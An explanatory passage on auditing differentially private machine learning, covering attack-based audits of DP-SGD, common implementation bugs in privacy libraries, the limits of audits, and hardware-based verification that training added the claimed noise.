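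Some of the gap between the measured and claimed ε in earlier audits came from weak attacks. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) strengthened the attack by choosing starting parameters that made the canary as visible as possible. This is a fair test because the privacy proof holds for any starting parameters. For models with ε = 10, an attacker who saw only the final model obtained lower bounds on ε of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 training records, the bounds rose to 7.21 and 6.95. For a neural network, the developer should therefore report the usual ε and treat any extra protection from hiding intermediate models as unproven.

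### Faults in real code

Audits and code reviews have found many ways that code can break a privacy guarantee. The table also includes layers that mix examples within a batch and noise generated with floating-point arithmetic, both of which ordinary audits can easily miss.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Noise scaled to the wrong threshold | A strong audit gives a bound above the claimed ε |
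| Clipping after averaging | One long planted gradient can dominate the update |
| Dividing gradients by the batch size before clipping | Clipping shortens almost no gradients |
| Layers that mix examples | An example's gradient changes when the rest of its batch changes |
| Statistics computed from unclipped data | One outlier moves the result by more than the stated sensitivity |
| Settings read from the private data | The program takes a different path on a neighbouring dataset |
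| Invalid numbers in a record | The output becomes invalid too |
| Floating-point noise | Some outputs are possible for only one of two neighbouring datasets |

Errors in clipping and adding noise are common and hard to detect, and the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues found bugs that earlier audits had missed. For example, dividing gradients by the batch size before clipping them is an easy mistake to overlook, because the code still clips each gradient separately. With C = 1 and a batch of 4,000, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 0.00125, so clipping leaves it unchanged. A gradient of length 4,000 can contribute 1 to the average instead of the permitted 0.00025. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) traces this fault to a published refinement of DP-SGD. Its single-run audit detected the fault at every privacy level tested, while an older method missed it when the claimed ε was large.

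Unusually good accuracy can also be a sign that a training method leaks more than it claims. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audited an open-source method that had outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30 and showed, with 99.9999999% confidence, that it did not satisfy its claimed guarantee.

An audit that plants gradients can miss layers that mix examples, such as batch normalisation, because a planted gradient never passes through the layers. To test for mixing directly, one can compute the same example's gradient in two batches whose other examples differ, keeping any other randomness fixed, and check that the two gradients match.

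Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, check the program's internal steps instead of attacking its output. They run the program on one dataset and record the result of every noisy operation. Then they run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random seed and force each noisy operation to return its recorded result. Everything outside those operations should be identical in the two runs, except that the inputs to the noisy operations may differ by up to the stated sensitivity.

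This method found 13 violations in an audit of 12 open-source libraries. A SmartNoise function clipped the data but then computed a covariance from the unclipped original. Diffprivlib's linear regression calculated a sensitivity from only the lower limit of each feature, so a range from 0 to 10 gave a sensitivity of zero. Its logistic regression read the list of classes from the private labels, so a single patient with a rare disease could add a class to the model. MOSTLY AI's software applied two noisy operations to a column but counted only one against the privacy budget. The Opacus violation was the data-dependent divisor described earlier. Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first fault in each implementation, so there may be more.

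They also gave the libraries infinities and NaN ("not a number") as inputs. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN can pass a check that a value is within its limits. One NaN in a gradient can turn the whole sum into NaN and reveal that the record behind that gradient was present. Of the libraries tested, only Google's handled these inputs correctly throughout.

Floating-point noise can also leak information through the gaps mentioned earlier. Suppose a faulty generator produces only multiples of 0.4. A true count of 412 can give 412.4, 412.8 or 413.2, while a count of 413 can give 413.4 or 413.8 but never 413.2, so anyone who sees 413.2 can rule out 413. Real gaps are far smaller, so a histogram of the noise looks right and an audit based on thresholds would probably miss them. For counts, exactly sampled whole-number noise avoids the problem because every count can then produce every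 whole number.

If a developer publishes the random seed so that others can reproduce the run, anyone can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

### Why passing an audit is not proof

An audit tests only particular attacks on particular records. Another canary might leak more, or a fault might appear only on data the auditor did not try. If a program exposes a record in 0.01% of runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. VaultGemma's memorisation test has the same limitation, because it covered only one kind of leak in a sample of the data.

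Developers can also lower an audit's result without improving the proven guarantee. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) score the training examples with the privately trained model and remove those that look most unusual. If the code always removes the same number, adding one record changes the remaining data by only one record, so the usual proof still works. The filter removes canaries so effectively that in many tests the audited ε fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy, while the proven ε stayed the same.

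Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered method may leak less, or that current audits may be unable to detect what it leaks. They also tried canaries designed to evade the filter, and the audited ε still improved. But the filter may also reduce the influence of real people whose records are unusual enough to resemble canaries, and it harmed small groups more. An audited ε near zero is useful evidence about known attacks, but it can't replace the proven value.

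### Letting outsiders verify the training

Audits and code reviews don't show that a company ran the code it described. Noise reduces accuracy, so a company has a reason to leave it out. Ge and colleagues cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with privacy switched off.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed a stated procedure without revealing the data. According to Ge and colleagues, this can make training take more than 1,000 times the computing resources, even for a model with 10 million parameters. Trusted hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and issues a signed statement of which program ran, adds less overhead. But most GPUs lack efficient support for it, and training entirely on a trusted CPU took 8 to 9 times as long on language models and about 20 times as long on CIFAR-10.

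Ge and colleagues split the work between an ordinary GPU, which computes, clips and adds up the gradients, and a trusted CPU, which stores the model, draws the noise and recomputes a random selection of the GPU's results. This increased running time by 4.4% to 14.9% in their language-model tests.

Random checks catch frequent cheating but can miss a few forged steps. If the CPU checked 10% of steps, for example, it would miss all of 50 forged steps 0.5% of the time, and all of 5 forged steps 59% of the time. Ge and colleagues tested three ways of forging gradients to improve accuracy. Fewer than 50 forged steps gave little or no benefit and no measurable increase in membership leakage, but other attacks might do better. A cheater could also pass off small changes as rounding error, because GPUs and CPUs give slightly different results even without cheating. The system therefore adds up the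 small discrepancies it finds and limits their total.

Anyone relying on the certificate must still trust the chip maker and its signing keys. They must also trust that the company supplied the right data, defined the protected unit sensibly and did not release other models trained on the same records. The company still sees the raw data, so the certificate protects people only from what the released model reveals.

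The certified procedure must also be private. Ge and colleagues' formula for DP-SGD divides by the actual batch size, the unsafe divisor described earlier. A certificate for a run that followed this formula would confirm that the noise was added, but the stated ε could still be wrong.
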